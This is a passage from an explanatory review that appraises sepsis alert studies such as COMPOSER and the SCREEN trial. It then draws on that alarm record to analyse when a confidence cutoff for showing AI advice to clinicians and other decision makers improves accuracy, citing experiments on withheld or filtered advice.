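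### Deaths before and after COMPOSER

The university's two emergency departments began using COMPOSER in December 2022. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, compared 5,065 sepsis patients from the 705 days before the launch with 1,152 from the 145 days after it. Alerts went to nurses, who decided whether to involve a physician.

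There were about 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse. That is close to one alert for every patient with sepsis, whereas TREWS flagged about three encounters for each true case. Nurses closed only 5.9% of the alerts without responding, and in over half of cases they said they would notify a physician immediately. Their responses stayed much the same over the five months, but there were too few alerts for this to be a strong test of whether nurses would tire of them.

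While COMPOSER was in use, 9.5% of patients with sepsis died in hospital. A statistical model fitted to data from the earlier period predicted that 11.4% would have died without it, a difference of 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5). Boussina and colleagues estimated that this difference amounted to 22 lives saved.

More than half of that difference, 1.1 points, comes from the forecast that the death rate would have risen without COMPOSER. The actual rate before COMPOSER was 10.3%, only 0.8 points higher than afterwards. A rise is possible, since the later period included a winter, but if the forecast was one point too high, most of the benefit would disappear.

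The changes in treatment also look small beside the fall in deaths. About 21 more patients than expected received antibiotics within the recommended time (84.6% rather than 82.8%). For antibiotics to explain the 22 lives saved, nearly every one of those additional patients would have had to survive because of timely treatment. COMPOSER may have helped in other ways. More patients with shock or low blood pressure received the recommended fluids, and some treatment that would have met the target anyway may have started sooner. But the true effect on deaths was probably smaller than 1.9 percentage points.

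Mortality fell significantly at only one of the two sites, a hospital that serves many poorer patients. The study also left out harms to people without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics.

Other before-and-after studies show how easily this design can produce an implausible benefit. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* examined one health system that made Epic's sepsis scores visible to clinicians in August 2024. Over the next four months, 1.21% of 14,254 inpatients died, compared with an expected 1.82%. That is about 87 fewer deaths than the 259 expected. If sepsis contributed to a third of deaths there, as it does in US hospitals generally, the alerts would have had to prevent nearly all deaths involving sepsis to produce this drop. Something else must have improved too, or the expected death rate was too high.

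Long-term trends can also look like the effect of an alert. *Digital innovation in healthcare* covers 718,000 patients at four British hospital groups from 2010 to 2020. The odds of death were 5% to 12% lower after the groups introduced their new systems, but once the researchers adjusted for existing trends, the reduction was significant at only two of the three groups that had introduced sepsis screening.

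### The SCREEN trial

The SCREEN trial, by far the largest randomized trial described here, used a much simpler alert based on the quick Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (qSOFA), which checks for fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. The alert fired if a patient had at least two of these signs within 12 hours. Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues (2024) reported the trial in *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*.

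The researchers randomized 45 wards at five Saudi hospitals to switch the alert on at different times between October 2019 and July 2021, the same stepped-wedge design as the Dutch prescribing trial. Before a ward switched the alert on, the software recorded alerts without showing them. The researchers analysed 60,055 patients.

According to *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial*, the alert appeared as a pop-up and on a handheld device that the ward's charge nurse carried. The alert included instructions for the nurse to notify the physician and for the physician to assess the patient. The hospitals trained staff before each ward started using the alert, then audited staff responses and gave feedback.

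The figures below come from the appraisal of the trial by Critical Care Reviews. A ratio below 1 favours the alert.

| Outcome | Alert visible | Alert hidden | Adjusted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital within 90 days | 3.2% | 3.1% | 0.85 |
| Drugs to raise blood pressure | 2.9% | 2.8% | 0.86 |
| New drug-resistant bacteria | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.88 |
| New dialysis or similar treatment | 4.5% | 3.6% | 1.20 |
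| Emergency resuscitation call | 1.0% | 0.6% | 1.24 |
| New *C. difficile* infection | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.30 |

Before adjustment, death rates were almost identical whether the alert was visible or hidden. After adjustment for the date, the ward and other differences, the visible alert was associated with a 15% relative reduction in deaths (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%). This implies that about 3.7% of the patients on wards with the visible alert would have died without it, well above the 3.1% who died while it was hidden.

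The results needed adjustment because the trial ran through the pandemic and wards switched the alert on as the trial progressed, so most patients with the visible alert came later. They were more than twice as likely to have COVID-19 on admission (11.8% compared with 5.2%). The size of the estimated benefit therefore depends on how well the statistical model separated the effect of the alert from everything else that changed in those two years. Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality. Well, not really* makes this objection. It also criticises the choice of deaths in hospital as the main outcome, since a patient who went home and died a week later would count as a survivor.

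As with COMPOSER, the increase in treatment seems too small to explain the estimated reduction in deaths. In the trial, an estimated one death was avoided for every 206 patients screened, or about 143 deaths in all. Any benefit should have come mainly through the 4,299 patients who triggered a visible alert. They were more likely than patients with hidden alerts to receive intravenous fluids within 12 hours (14.4% compared with 6.8%), a difference of about 330 people. They were also more likely to start new antibiotics during their ward stay (80.8% compared with 72.2%), a difference of about 370. Even if the alerts caused all of these additional treatments, one death avoided for every two or three more people treated seems too many. Closer monitoring by nurses may explain some of the estimated benefit, but chance or imperfect adjustment probably explains some too.

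*C. difficile* is a bowel infection that often follows antibiotic treatment, so the rise in cases may be a side effect of treating more people. The harms, like the fall in deaths, are adjusted estimates from the same trial, so any doubt about the fall in deaths on those grounds applies equally to the harms. *Electronic sepsis screening and mortality* notes that the additional resuscitation calls may not reflect more cardiac arrests. Staff watching for deterioration may call for help sooner.

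Staff responded well for such a crude alert. Nurses acknowledged alerts for 73% of the patients who triggered them, and physicians for 72%. The alert fired for 14.6% of patients, more than twice the share that TREWS flagged, so a high alert rate did not by itself stop staff from responding. Training and audit probably helped.

### Smaller randomized trials

Tarabichi and colleagues tested the first Epic model, which performed poorly in Michigan, at a single US emergency department. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* reports that they randomly assigned patients between August and December 2019. Staff saw alerts for 285 of the patients in the final analysis, while the software recorded alerts for the other 313 without showing them. The alert also notified a pharmacist.

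Patients whose alerts were visible received antibiotics after 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the rest. In the 28 days after arrival, they spent 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5. This is better evidence than a before-and-after study because alert visibility was randomized. But the trial was small, took place at one hospital, and cannot separate the effect of the model from that of the pharmacist, since the comparison group had neither.

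A trial at a Thai emergency department randomly assigned clinical shifts to have a machine-learning sepsis alert on or off. Al-Juhani, Desoky and colleagues (2025) report in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* that 68% of patients received antibiotics within an hour of their first assessment when the alert was on, compared with 60% when it was off. Staff who worked both kinds of shift may have used what they learned from the alerts during shifts without them, which would make the difference look smaller.

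An earlier trial by Downing and colleagues found no benefit. They randomized 1,123 ward patients at a US teaching hospital to usual care or an alert based on vital signs, laboratory results and doctors' orders. Within three hours, 35% of patients in the alert group had a new antibiotic order, compared with 37% in the usual-care group. Deaths and transfers to intensive care did not differ significantly either.

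A newer trial, which tested a machine-learning alert, also found no benefit. *Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* (2025) describes the alert, used at four children's emergency departments in Colorado. It identified children at high risk of septic shock, a dangerous fall in circulation caused by sepsis, so that treatment could start before shock set in. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* gives the main treatment result as 39.0% compared with 38.9%, and reports no material effect on the number of children who developed shock or on the time to antibiotics.

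An alert that makes doctors follow a guideline more closely will also increase any overtreatment the guideline causes. In *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care*, software paged doctors who already suspected sepsis when a patient was at risk of missing part of the recommended three-hour treatment. The pages made doctors significantly more likely to order the full treatment. But doctors often stopped the antibiotics early, and many patients' cultures grew nothing, which suggests that some patients had never needed the treatment.

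The combined evidence does not settle whether sepsis alerts reduce deaths. *From AUC to Action* (Kshatri, 2026) cites a review of 22 emergency department studies in which alerts were associated with a 19% lower risk of death, but only one of the studies was a randomized trial. Across seven randomized trials published by June 2024, which included 3,409 patients with sepsis, the odds of death were on average 16% lower with alerts, with a confidence interval from 40% lower to 18% higher. In the four trials that measured time to antibiotics, patients in the alert groups received them only about five minutes sooner.

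### Does precision explain which alerts helped?

If precision were decisive, the systems with the best models should have had the best results.

| Alert | Type | Who received it and what followed | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCREEN | Three-sign rule | Nurse and physician, with training and audit | 15% lower adjusted risk of death |
| Tarabichi and colleagues | First Epic model | Emergency staff and a pharmacist | Antibiotics 42 minutes sooner |
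| COMPOSER | Machine learning with a confidence gate | Nurse, who decided whether to tell a physician | Deaths 1.9 points below forecast |
| Downing and colleagues | Rule based on several measurements | Ward clinicians | No significant difference |
| Colorado children's trial | Machine learning | Emergency staff | No material effect |

Trials that used a three-sign rule and a weak Epic model had favourable results, while a purpose-built machine learning model had no effect. Precision alone would not lead one to expect this. With the first Epic model, patients got antibiotics sooner in the trial by Tarabichi and colleagues, but staff at Yale left most of its alerts unacknowledged. Taj and colleagues conclude that the benefit seems to depend as much on who receives alerts and how they act as on the model's accuracy.

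That conclusion is reasonable, but it relies on comparing very different studies. The trials measured different outcomes, and staff at some hospitals may already have been so fast that an alert could help little. The successful programmes also tended to combine training, a named recipient and an expected response, so it is hard to say which of these mattered.

A study of a deterioration alert provides more specific evidence that the required response matters. When a patient's score on the Epic Deterioration Index passed a threshold, a nurse and a physician had to meet to discuss the patient. Gallo and colleagues compared patients just above the threshold with those just below it, who should have been almost equally ill. The meeting was associated with a fall of 10.4 percentage points in the share of patients whose care had to be escalated. According to AgileMD, which sells the score that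 came first, the same index was one of the worst of six scores that Yale compared. A mediocre score may therefore be good enough to decide which patients a nurse and a physician should discuss.

Unlike trials of a whole system, this design also provides evidence on whether to change the threshold, because it compares the borderline patients whom a small change would affect. If those just above the threshold benefit from a meeting, those just below probably would too, which is an argument for lowering it as long as staff have time for more meetings.

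Staffing and precision partly overlap as explanations, because a person who checks alerts first makes the remaining ones more credible. Taj and colleagues describe a system for deteriorating patients at 19 US hospitals in which remote nurses reviewed the model's scores. Hospitals that used it had a 16% lower adjusted risk of death within 30 days of an alert than hospitals that had not yet adopted it, though the hospitals did not adopt it in random order. Arkansas HIMSS's *Sepsis case study* (2024) describes a similar arrangement at two facilities, where a dedicated virtual nurse checked sepsis alerts.

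The threshold determines whether a hospital has enough staff for such a check. TREWS flagged about 43 encounters a day across five hospitals. At ten minutes each, checking them would take one nurse about seven hours. The Epic model at Yale fired about 460 times a day, which would take 77 hours at the same rate, although many of those alerts may have been quick repeats. A hospital with a low threshold can still get good responses, but it needs more staff time to do so.

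The SEPTIC trial in New York was designed to isolate the effect of who receives a sepsis alert. Veeva's *Sepsis electronic prompting for timely intervention and care for emergency department patients* describes how researchers randomly assigned patients to no alerts, alerts for nurses, alerts for prescribers, or alerts for both. All the alerts used the same older criteria for widespread inflammation, so their precision should be about equal in every group. BiotechHunter's *Sepsis Electronic Prompting for Timely Intervention and Care for Emergency Department Patients* lists 25,668 participants in the emergency department part, which finished in July 2024. A trial that large should be able to detect even a modest advantage for alerting nurses over alerting prescribers.

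## What the alarm record predicts for an AI advice cutoff

A developer choosing an AI cutoff cannot simply copy the rule for setting an alarm threshold, because withheld advice does a different kind of harm from a missed alarm, and wrong advice does a different kind of harm from a false alarm.

### Where the comparison with alarms fails

A silent alarm normally means that all is well, but withheld AI advice means only "no opinion", or at most that the case was hard for the AI. A nurse who relaxes when a sepsis alarm stays silent is usually right to do so, but a radiologist who relaxed because the mammography software left a scan untagged would be taking less care over the scans the software could not classify confidently.

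An alarm is meant to detect one event, so the direct harm of a false alarm is an unnecessary response. Wrong advice, by contrast, can lead a doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis or accept an incorrect one, and one of these errors may be far worse than the other. A single confidence cutoff doesn't account for that difference. The German mammography software avoids this problem by using separate cutoffs for its "normal" tag and its high-suspicion alert.

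Alarms also interrupt other work, often when nobody is looking at the problem. Advice tends to come when someone is already making a decision, so reading it may take only seconds. If the AI withholds correct advice, the person still decides and may well be right. But some advice does interrupt. Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard (2024) point out that the usual confidence threshold for autocomplete doesn't directly account for the effort of switching from typing to reading, or the time spent deciding whether to accept a suggestion.

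Alarms and AI advisers also differ in precision. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) reports that 85% to 99.4% of clinical alarms are invalid. Few developers would release an AI adviser that was wrong that often. Much of the evidence for severe alert fatigue therefore comes from alarms far less precise than any adviser worth using.

### The cutoff when people don't tire of advice

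Suppose first that people treat each piece of advice in the same way however much they see. For a given kind of case, let *A* be the AI's accuracy, *H* the person's accuracy alone, and *a* the chance that the person adopts the advice. Showing it raises accuracy by *a*·(*A* − *H*). If *R* is the gain in accuracy that would just repay the time spent reading, the system should show its advice when:

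*a*·(*A* − *H*) > *R*, or equivalently *A* > *H* + *R*/*a*

If reading the advice takes no time or effort, the best cutoff is the person's own accuracy on such cases. Advice that is 60% accurate helps someone who would be right half the time, but advice that is 90% accurate harms a specialist who would be right 95% of the time, so no fixed cutoff, such as 90%, can suit both.

Horvitz applied an early version of this reasoning in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) to LookOut, a program that read a user's emails and offered to create calendar appointments from them. Horvitz assigned a value to each of the four combinations of whether the program acted and whether the user wanted help. The alarm threshold rule then applies to the probability that the user wants help. If unwanted help does one unit of harm and wanted help does three units of good, the program should act when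 that probability is above 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. LookOut could also ask the user when it was unsure, an option that most alarms lack.

Code editors use cutoffs about this low. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain how to train a code-suggestion model to make a suggestion only when the chance that the programmer will accept it is above 25%. The model earns 0.75 points for an accepted suggestion, loses 0.25 for a rejected one, and scores zero if it suggests nothing, so its average score for suggesting is positive only above that cutoff. Jackson and colleagues also report that GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant, skipped suggestions when a filter score fell below 15%.

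These cutoffs probably work because a programmer can dismiss a bad suggestion at a glance. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (2023), which draws on data from Copilot users, bases its cutoff on how long a suggestion takes to check and how much time it saves. In a simplified version, if checking takes three seconds and an accepted suggestion saves 12, the cutoff is 3/12, or 25%. Halving the checking time would halve the cutoff. However, acceptance is an imperfect measure of value. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, focusing heavily on acceptance rates could favour many simple, short suggestions.

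A confidence score gives the developer information about *A* but not about *H*. *Should I stay or should I show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) instead bases the cutoff on how much the advice is expected to reduce the person's error. The researchers proved that a system allowed to show only a limited share of its advice should choose the cases where this reduction is largest, and should withhold any advice that would do harm on average. They tested this on recorded decisions about whether emails were genuine or fraudulent. People were right about 79% of the time unaided and 76% with a prediction for every email. Accuracy was about 81% when the researchers' policy chose which predictions to show, up to 30% of the total. A simpler policy that showed predictions for the most uncertain emails never did better than showing none.

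This policy is harder to build than a confidence cutoff because the developer needs records of people deciding similar cases both with and without advice.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI system's cases fall into five equal groups, in which it is right 55%, 65%, 75%, 85% and 95% of the time. The person is right 70% of the time in every group, and reading the advice takes no time or effort. The last two columns of the table show the share of all decisions that are correct.

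| Cutoff | Coverage | Precision | Person follows all advice shown | Person follows a share equal to precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0% | – | 70% | 70% |
| 95% | 20% | 95% | 75% | 74.8% |
| 85% | 40% | 90% | 78% | 77.2% |
| 75% | 60% | 85% | 79% | 77.7% |
| 65% | 80% | 80% | 78% | 76.4% |
| 55% | 100% | 75% | 75% | 73.8% |

The best cutoff is 75%. Lowering it to 65% would replace some of the person's answers with worse ones. Raising it to 85% would lose a five-percentage-point improvement in a fifth of the cases, or one point overall. A cutoff of 95% would do no better than showing everything.

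The best cutoff changes if the same cases are hard for both the AI and the person. Suppose the person is right 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time in the five groups. The average is still 70%, but the AI is now five points better in every group. Showing all of its advice gives 75% accuracy, compared with 73% at the old cutoff. A developer who knew only the person's average accuracy would set the cutoff too high.

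Moving the system to another site can also change the best cutoff. If staff at the new site are right 80% of the time in every group, the best cutoff rises to 85%. It also rises if the staff are as accurate as those at the original site but the AI's accuracy is ten points below its stated confidence, because advice labelled 75% is then right only 65% of the time.

The method depends on confidence scores that separate the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, a property that *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) calls metacognitive sensitivity. If the scores carried no information, the AI would be right 75% of the time in every group. A cutoff that hid two of the five groups would then lower overall accuracy from 75% to 73%.

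### How much fatigue would justify a higher cutoff

In the original example, full adoption of the advice improves accuracy by nine points at a cutoff of 75% and by eight points at 85%. If people adopt 60% of the advice at the lower cutoff, accuracy improves by 5.4 points, and they would have to adopt 67.5% at the higher cutoff to match that. Whatever the starting rate, raising the cutoff improves accuracy only if the adoption rate rises by more than 12.5% in relative terms (9/8 = 1.125). If people already adopt more than 89% of the advice at the lower cutoff, raising the cutoff cannot improve accuracy.

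Greater precision alone might not produce that increase. The higher cutoff raises precision from 85% to 90%, a relative gain of 5.9%. If people followed a share of the advice equal to its precision, as they roughly do with alarms in some experiments, 75% would remain the best cutoff. The real effect may be even weaker, because students in the chemical plant experiments who could not check alarms already responded to nearly all of them at 70% precision. The same matching assumption moved the best threshold much further in the earlier alarm example, where precision varied far more.

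People may learn more from disagreements, since advice that matches their own answer doesn't change it. If each question has two possible answers and the AI's errors are unrelated to the person's, the AI would be right in 71% of disagreements at a cutoff of 75% and in 79% at a cutoff of 85%. If people adopted the advice at those rates, adoption would rise by 12.1%, and the two cutoffs would be nearly tied.

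The best evidence for a higher cutoff is that advice may be more persuasive when it is rare. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) reports that people who saw an algorithm's risk predictions at random times adopted 68.3% of those that differed from their own, compared with 30.5% for people who always saw the same algorithm's predictions. Noti and Chen caution that their experiment did not isolate the cause of this gap. If rarity explains most of it, an increase well above 12.5% is plausible.

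### When silence makes decisions worse

So far the example has assumed that people decide as well when the AI withholds its advice as they would if they had never had an AI. But they may put in less effort because they expect help, or misinterpret the lack of advice. If this lowers their accuracy by *D*, the system should show its advice when *a*·(*A* − *H*) + *D* > *R*.

Suppose silence lowers accuracy by three points, people adopt 60% of the advice they see, and reading it takes no time or effort. Advice then becomes worth showing at 65% accuracy instead of 70%, even though the person alone would be right 70% of the time. This weakens the case for raising the cutoff from 75% to 85%, because the silence penalty would apply to three groups instead of two. To make up for this, adoption would have to rise from 60% to 75%, twice the increase needed without the penalty.

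Silence could also make people more careful, which would favour a higher cutoff. In a fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), people spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certain to be true than when it rated it 50% likely. A message saying that the AI is unsure might prompt similar care, but a blank space might not, because people could mistake it for an all-clear.

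### Low-confidence advice that people can judge

The rule so far treats people as equally likely to adopt right and wrong advice. If they can tell the two apart, even imperfectly, advice less accurate than their own judgement can still help.

In the group where the AI is right 65% of the time, again with two possible answers and unrelated errors, the AI is right and the person wrong in 19.5% of cases, and the person is right and the AI wrong in 24.5%. Someone who adopted the advice equally often in both situations would lose accuracy, but someone who adopted it in 80% of the first and 40% of the second would gain 5.8 percentage points (0.8 × 19.5 − 0.4 × 24.5). At those rates, even advice in the 55% group would add 0.6 points, so the best policy would be to show all the advice unless reading it took appreciable time.

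The display can make advice easier to judge. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024), clinicians compared an AI's reading of a chest X-ray with similar labeled images. This display worked better than the others in the study. A developer who uses it could set a lower cutoff than one who shows only a diagnosis.

People also use their own confidence to decide whether to accept advice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases, from just 27 people, in which a person's first answer to a puzzle differed from the AI's. People switched to the AI's answer in 81.8% of cases when their initial confidence was lowest, but in 35.9% when it was highest. Relying on confidence in this way helps only if confident people are more often right.

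*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness — Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (2023) describes a limit on people's ability to judge advice. People adopt a larger share of wrong advice when it comes with a persuasive explanation, which could remove the gain in the 65% group.

Experts can also combine good information badly. According to *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025), a rational person who has information the AI lacks does best by combining it with the AI's probability, but may do worse by trusting the AI's probability over their own information. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they already knew.

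### Models of when an assistant should stay silent

**Estimating the response to each piece of advice.** Several models estimate how likely a person is to follow advice. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) shows that if people follow recommendations only some of the time, the best recommendation may differ from the best decision. *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (2023) adds an option to give no advice, so the AI can advise only at critical moments. The system in *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) estimates the chance that a person will accept advice, partly from their confidence, and compares the expected loss with and without it. *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) also accounts for how much contradiction a person will tolerate.

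Under the simple rule above, a low chance of acceptance justifies withholding advice only if reading it takes time or attention. If it took neither, advice better than the person's own judgement would be worth showing even to someone who would probably reject it.

**Pressure to follow a recommendation.** *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) gives a reason to withhold advice that is unrelated to fatigue. In its model, a judge decides whether to release a defendant, and being wrong feels worse after overruling the algorithm. If wrongly jailing and wrongly releasing someone do equal harm, the judge should jail a defendant only when the probability of a new offence or missed court date is above 50%. But if the algorithm recommends jail and the judge expects twice the blame for a wrongful release against its advice, that threshold falls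 to 33%. The judge would then jail a defendant whose probability is 40%, even though release would be the better choice.

Withholding the recommendation when the algorithm is least certain removes this pressure where the judge's own information matters most. The judge can also infer from a "don't know" that the risk is probably intermediate. In the model, a "don't know" is therefore a third recommendation, and the judge benefits from it only if they know what it means.

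**Keeping people's attention over time.** Steyvers and Mayer (2025), in *When not to help*, model a person who pays less attention after unnecessary advice. The person's engagement is the probability of following the next piece of advice. At the model's standard settings, it changes as follows:

1. If the person would have been right anyway, engagement falls by 30% of its current value, for example from 80% to 56%.
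2. If the advice corrects a mistake, engagement rises by 30% of the distance to 100%, for example from 80% to 86%.
3. If the person ignores the advice and gets the case wrong, engagement rises by the same amount.
4. If the AI stays silent and the person is right, engagement does not change. If the person is wrong, it rises.

Five unnecessary pieces of advice in a row would reduce engagement from 100% to 17%. The AI therefore plans its advice by weighing the benefit of advising now against the chance that the person will ignore later advice. In a simulation of 100 decisions that alternated between familiar and unfamiliar situations, people were right 91% of the time with planned advice, 85% with constant advice and 77% with none.

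The advantage of planning over constant advice depends heavily on how well people do alone. In further simulations, it was three points at the standard settings, where people never made mistakes in familiar situations. When they were right only 70% or 80% of the time in those situations, the best plan was to advise every time.

The model also assumes that the AI is always right, so people lose interest because the advice is redundant. It therefore covers alert fatigue but not the cry-wolf effect. Steyvers and Mayer did not test the model on people, and the little evidence available is mixed. Noti and Chen's results suggest that people respond less to advice when it is frequent, but in two experiments with 545 people in total, Giacchetta and colleagues found no significant fall in adherence when people saw more advice. Each person in those experiments classified only 20 items, which may be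 too few for fatigue to develop.

In the model behind the fact-checking experiment, whether hiding uncertain advice helps depends on how often people classify a statement correctly at each probability the AI might give that it is true. Suppose the AI gives one statement a 45% chance of being true and another 65%. If the system hides both figures, users who know how it works can infer only the average, 55%. Hiding the figures helps if people are more accurate working from 55% for both statements than they are, on average, with the separate figures. This could happen if AI input made people put in much less effort.

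Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found that people made less effort when the AI was confident, but the effect was too small to make hiding the AI's assessment worthwhile. They estimated that it was best to show it in every case that a person decides, though most of the predicted benefit came from confident assessments. In a design where the AI decided the confident cases by itself, showing people its assessment of the remaining cases raised predicted accuracy only from 74.8% to 75.1%. A cutoff that hid uncertain advice would therefore have lowered accuracy only slightly in this task, but there was little reason to have one.

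### Predictions for gated AI advice

The alarm record and these models together give six predictions:

1. People will accept advice more often when more of what they see is correct, as the students in the chemical plant experiments did with alarms. The effect should be strong when precision is low and weak once it is above about 70%.

2. Developers will need to reset the cutoff at each site. Sepsis thresholds did not transfer between the health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, and *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) defines alert fatigue by tolerances that differ between sites.

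3. People will read silence as information, whatever the developer intends. Busy students in the plant experiments seldom checked a green light, even when some were wrong.

4. Limiting the volume of advice will not by itself improve accuracy. Muting repeated sepsis alerts left their precision low, and Noti and Chen found that people did no better with randomly withheld advice than with constant advice.

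5. A graded display may work better than a single cutoff. The support from alarms is mixed, since likelihood alarms helped people who had no other evidence but did not help pilots who could see the traffic. For fact-checking, Agarwal and colleagues predicted 73.2% accuracy with a three-level display, 73.5% with exact probabilities and 67.3% with no AI assessment.

6. Fatigue will be weak where checking is cheap. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared among plant-experiment students who could check alarms, and Wickens and colleagues found no sign of it among air traffic controllers.

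## Studies in which AI advice was withheld or filtered

In most of the experiments described here, researchers withheld predictions they knew to be mostly wrong, withheld sound advice at random, or showed people a simplified version of the AI's output, rather than using the kind of confidence cutoff a working system needs. With these designs, researchers can test separately how people respond to silence, to less frequent advice and to less detailed advice. A field study in Kenyan clinics shows what happened when clinicians worked with filtered advice every day.

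### How clinicians interpret a missing prediction

Bondi and colleagues (2022) ran an early test of withholding AI advice in the wildlife-camera experiment mentioned at the start. According to Jabbour and colleagues, it showed that withholding advice can reduce the harm from an inaccurate AI. Participants made a single judgement about each photograph, so they saw either all of the AI's input or none of it.

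Doctors often make several decisions about the same patient, and an AI may advise on only some of them. Jabbour and colleagues studied this situation using written cases of acute respiratory failure, a dangerous breathing problem. Its common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition. A patient can have any combination of the three, and each is treated differently.

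The 259 clinicians each handled nine cases, the first three without AI. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw the AI's predictions for all three conditions. The remaining 134 saw a filtered set, in which a message that the model deferred to them replaced 28 of the 135 predictions. The main results cover only those 28, of which about one in ten was right.

| Decisions on the 28 mostly wrong predictions | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions hidden |
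|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Wrong predictions led clinicians to miss needed treatments and to give unneeded ones. Hiding the predictions brought unneeded treatments back to the level without AI, but missed treatments stayed as high as when clinicians saw the wrong predictions. The increase in missed treatments over the level without AI was statistically significant, although the seven-point difference in accuracy between hidden predictions and no AI was not. Jabbour and colleagues compared each group only with unaided decisions, so they did not test whether the five-point gain from hiding the predictions could be due to chance.

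This result is the clearest support for the prediction that people treat silence as information. Clinicians in the filtered group had to confirm, before continuing, that a deferral meant the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". Many still seem to have treated the missing prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition. The visible predictions may instead have drawn attention to the other conditions and made the hidden one easier to forget. Clinicians rated cases as slightly harder when the AI deferred (1.27 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 1.17 without AI), which does not suggest that they relaxed.

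Every clinician did the unaided cases first, so tiredness or haste may have contributed to the missed treatments later in the survey. But that would not easily explain why missed treatments increased in the filtered group while unneeded treatments did not.

Experience with decision support software may reduce the problem. Among the 78 clinicians who had used it in their practice, hiding the predictions restored accuracy to its unaided level, and missed treatments were two percentage points more common than without AI, compared with 13 points among the other 181 clinicians. Jabbour and colleagues did not design the study to compare these groups, and the experienced clinicians were also older and more likely to be physicians, so experience may not be the cause.

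Silence lowered clinicians' accuracy by seven points, which gives a rough value for the silence penalty in the earlier cutoff rule. Showing predictions that were 10% accurate to clinicians who were 62% accurate lowered accuracy by 12 points. This implies that clinicians adopted about 23% of the advice, since 0.23 × (62 − 10) is 12. At those values, showing a prediction would do as much harm as hiding it if the prediction had a 32% chance of being right (62 − 7/0.23). When an AI answers a yes-or-no question and its confidence is accurate, its preferred answer always has at least a 50% chance of being right, so no prediction would be worth hiding. But the silence penalty is uncertain, and if it were zero, the best cutoff would be the clinicians' own accuracy of 62%.

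Even an almost perfect filter would have had a modest effect overall. The 28 predictions were about a fifth of the 135, so hiding them would add about one percentage point to overall accuracy if clinicians responded to the rest in the same way in both groups. A filter that relied on the model's confidence would probably help less, because it would show some of the wrong predictions and hide more of the correct ones.

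### Whether withholding advice keeps people receptive

A working gate makes the advice people see both more accurate and less frequent, so if they accept a larger share of it, either change could be the reason.

Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, kept accuracy constant. They analysed data from 455 people recruited online who made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or planning for retirement. Each decision had four or five options, two of which were equally good. Participants chose an option, read the AI's advice and could then change their answer. They never learned whether they or the AI had been right.

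The experiment had three stages:

1. In the first two decisions, everyone received sound advice.
2. In two of the next four decisions, chosen at random, one group saw only "No advice available." In two of these four decisions, the AI advised the other group to choose the second good option, whatever they had picked.
3. In the last two decisions, everyone received a recommendation to switch to a good option. The researchers measured how often people accepted it.

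The AI withheld advice at random, and its advice was always sound, so the group that received only some of it had no accuracy-based reason to accept more of what it received. Wolczynski and colleagues also told this group that the AI would advise when it judged its input useful, so they tested the combined effect of selective advice and an explanation for the AI's silence.

The effect depended on how people rated their own financial skills. The researchers classed the 115 participants with the highest self-ratings as experts, without requiring any professional qualification.

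| | Advice on every decision | Some advice withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts who accepted later advice | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Others who accepted later advice | 73.4% | 68.1% |
| Mental burden reported by experts (1 to 5) | 2.64 | 2.14 |
| Mental burden reported by others (1 to 5) | 2.81 | 2.81 |

The difference between the two kinds of participant was statistically significant, but the fall among the others was not. Assuming both groups had the same mix of participants, overall acceptance was about 64% whether or not the AI withheld advice. Noti and Chen's finding that people adopted more than twice as much advice when it came at random times therefore does not seem to hold in general.

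Withholding advice seems to have prevented a decline in how often experts accepted it when their first answers were wrong. In these cases, experts who always received advice accepted it 57% of the time before the two decisions that differed between the groups and 41% from that point on, a decline that was only marginally significant (p = 0.08). Among experts with the selective adviser, acceptance rose from 61% to 67%. The groups started at similar rates, which suggests that the favourable description of the selective adviser was not enough to produce the effect.

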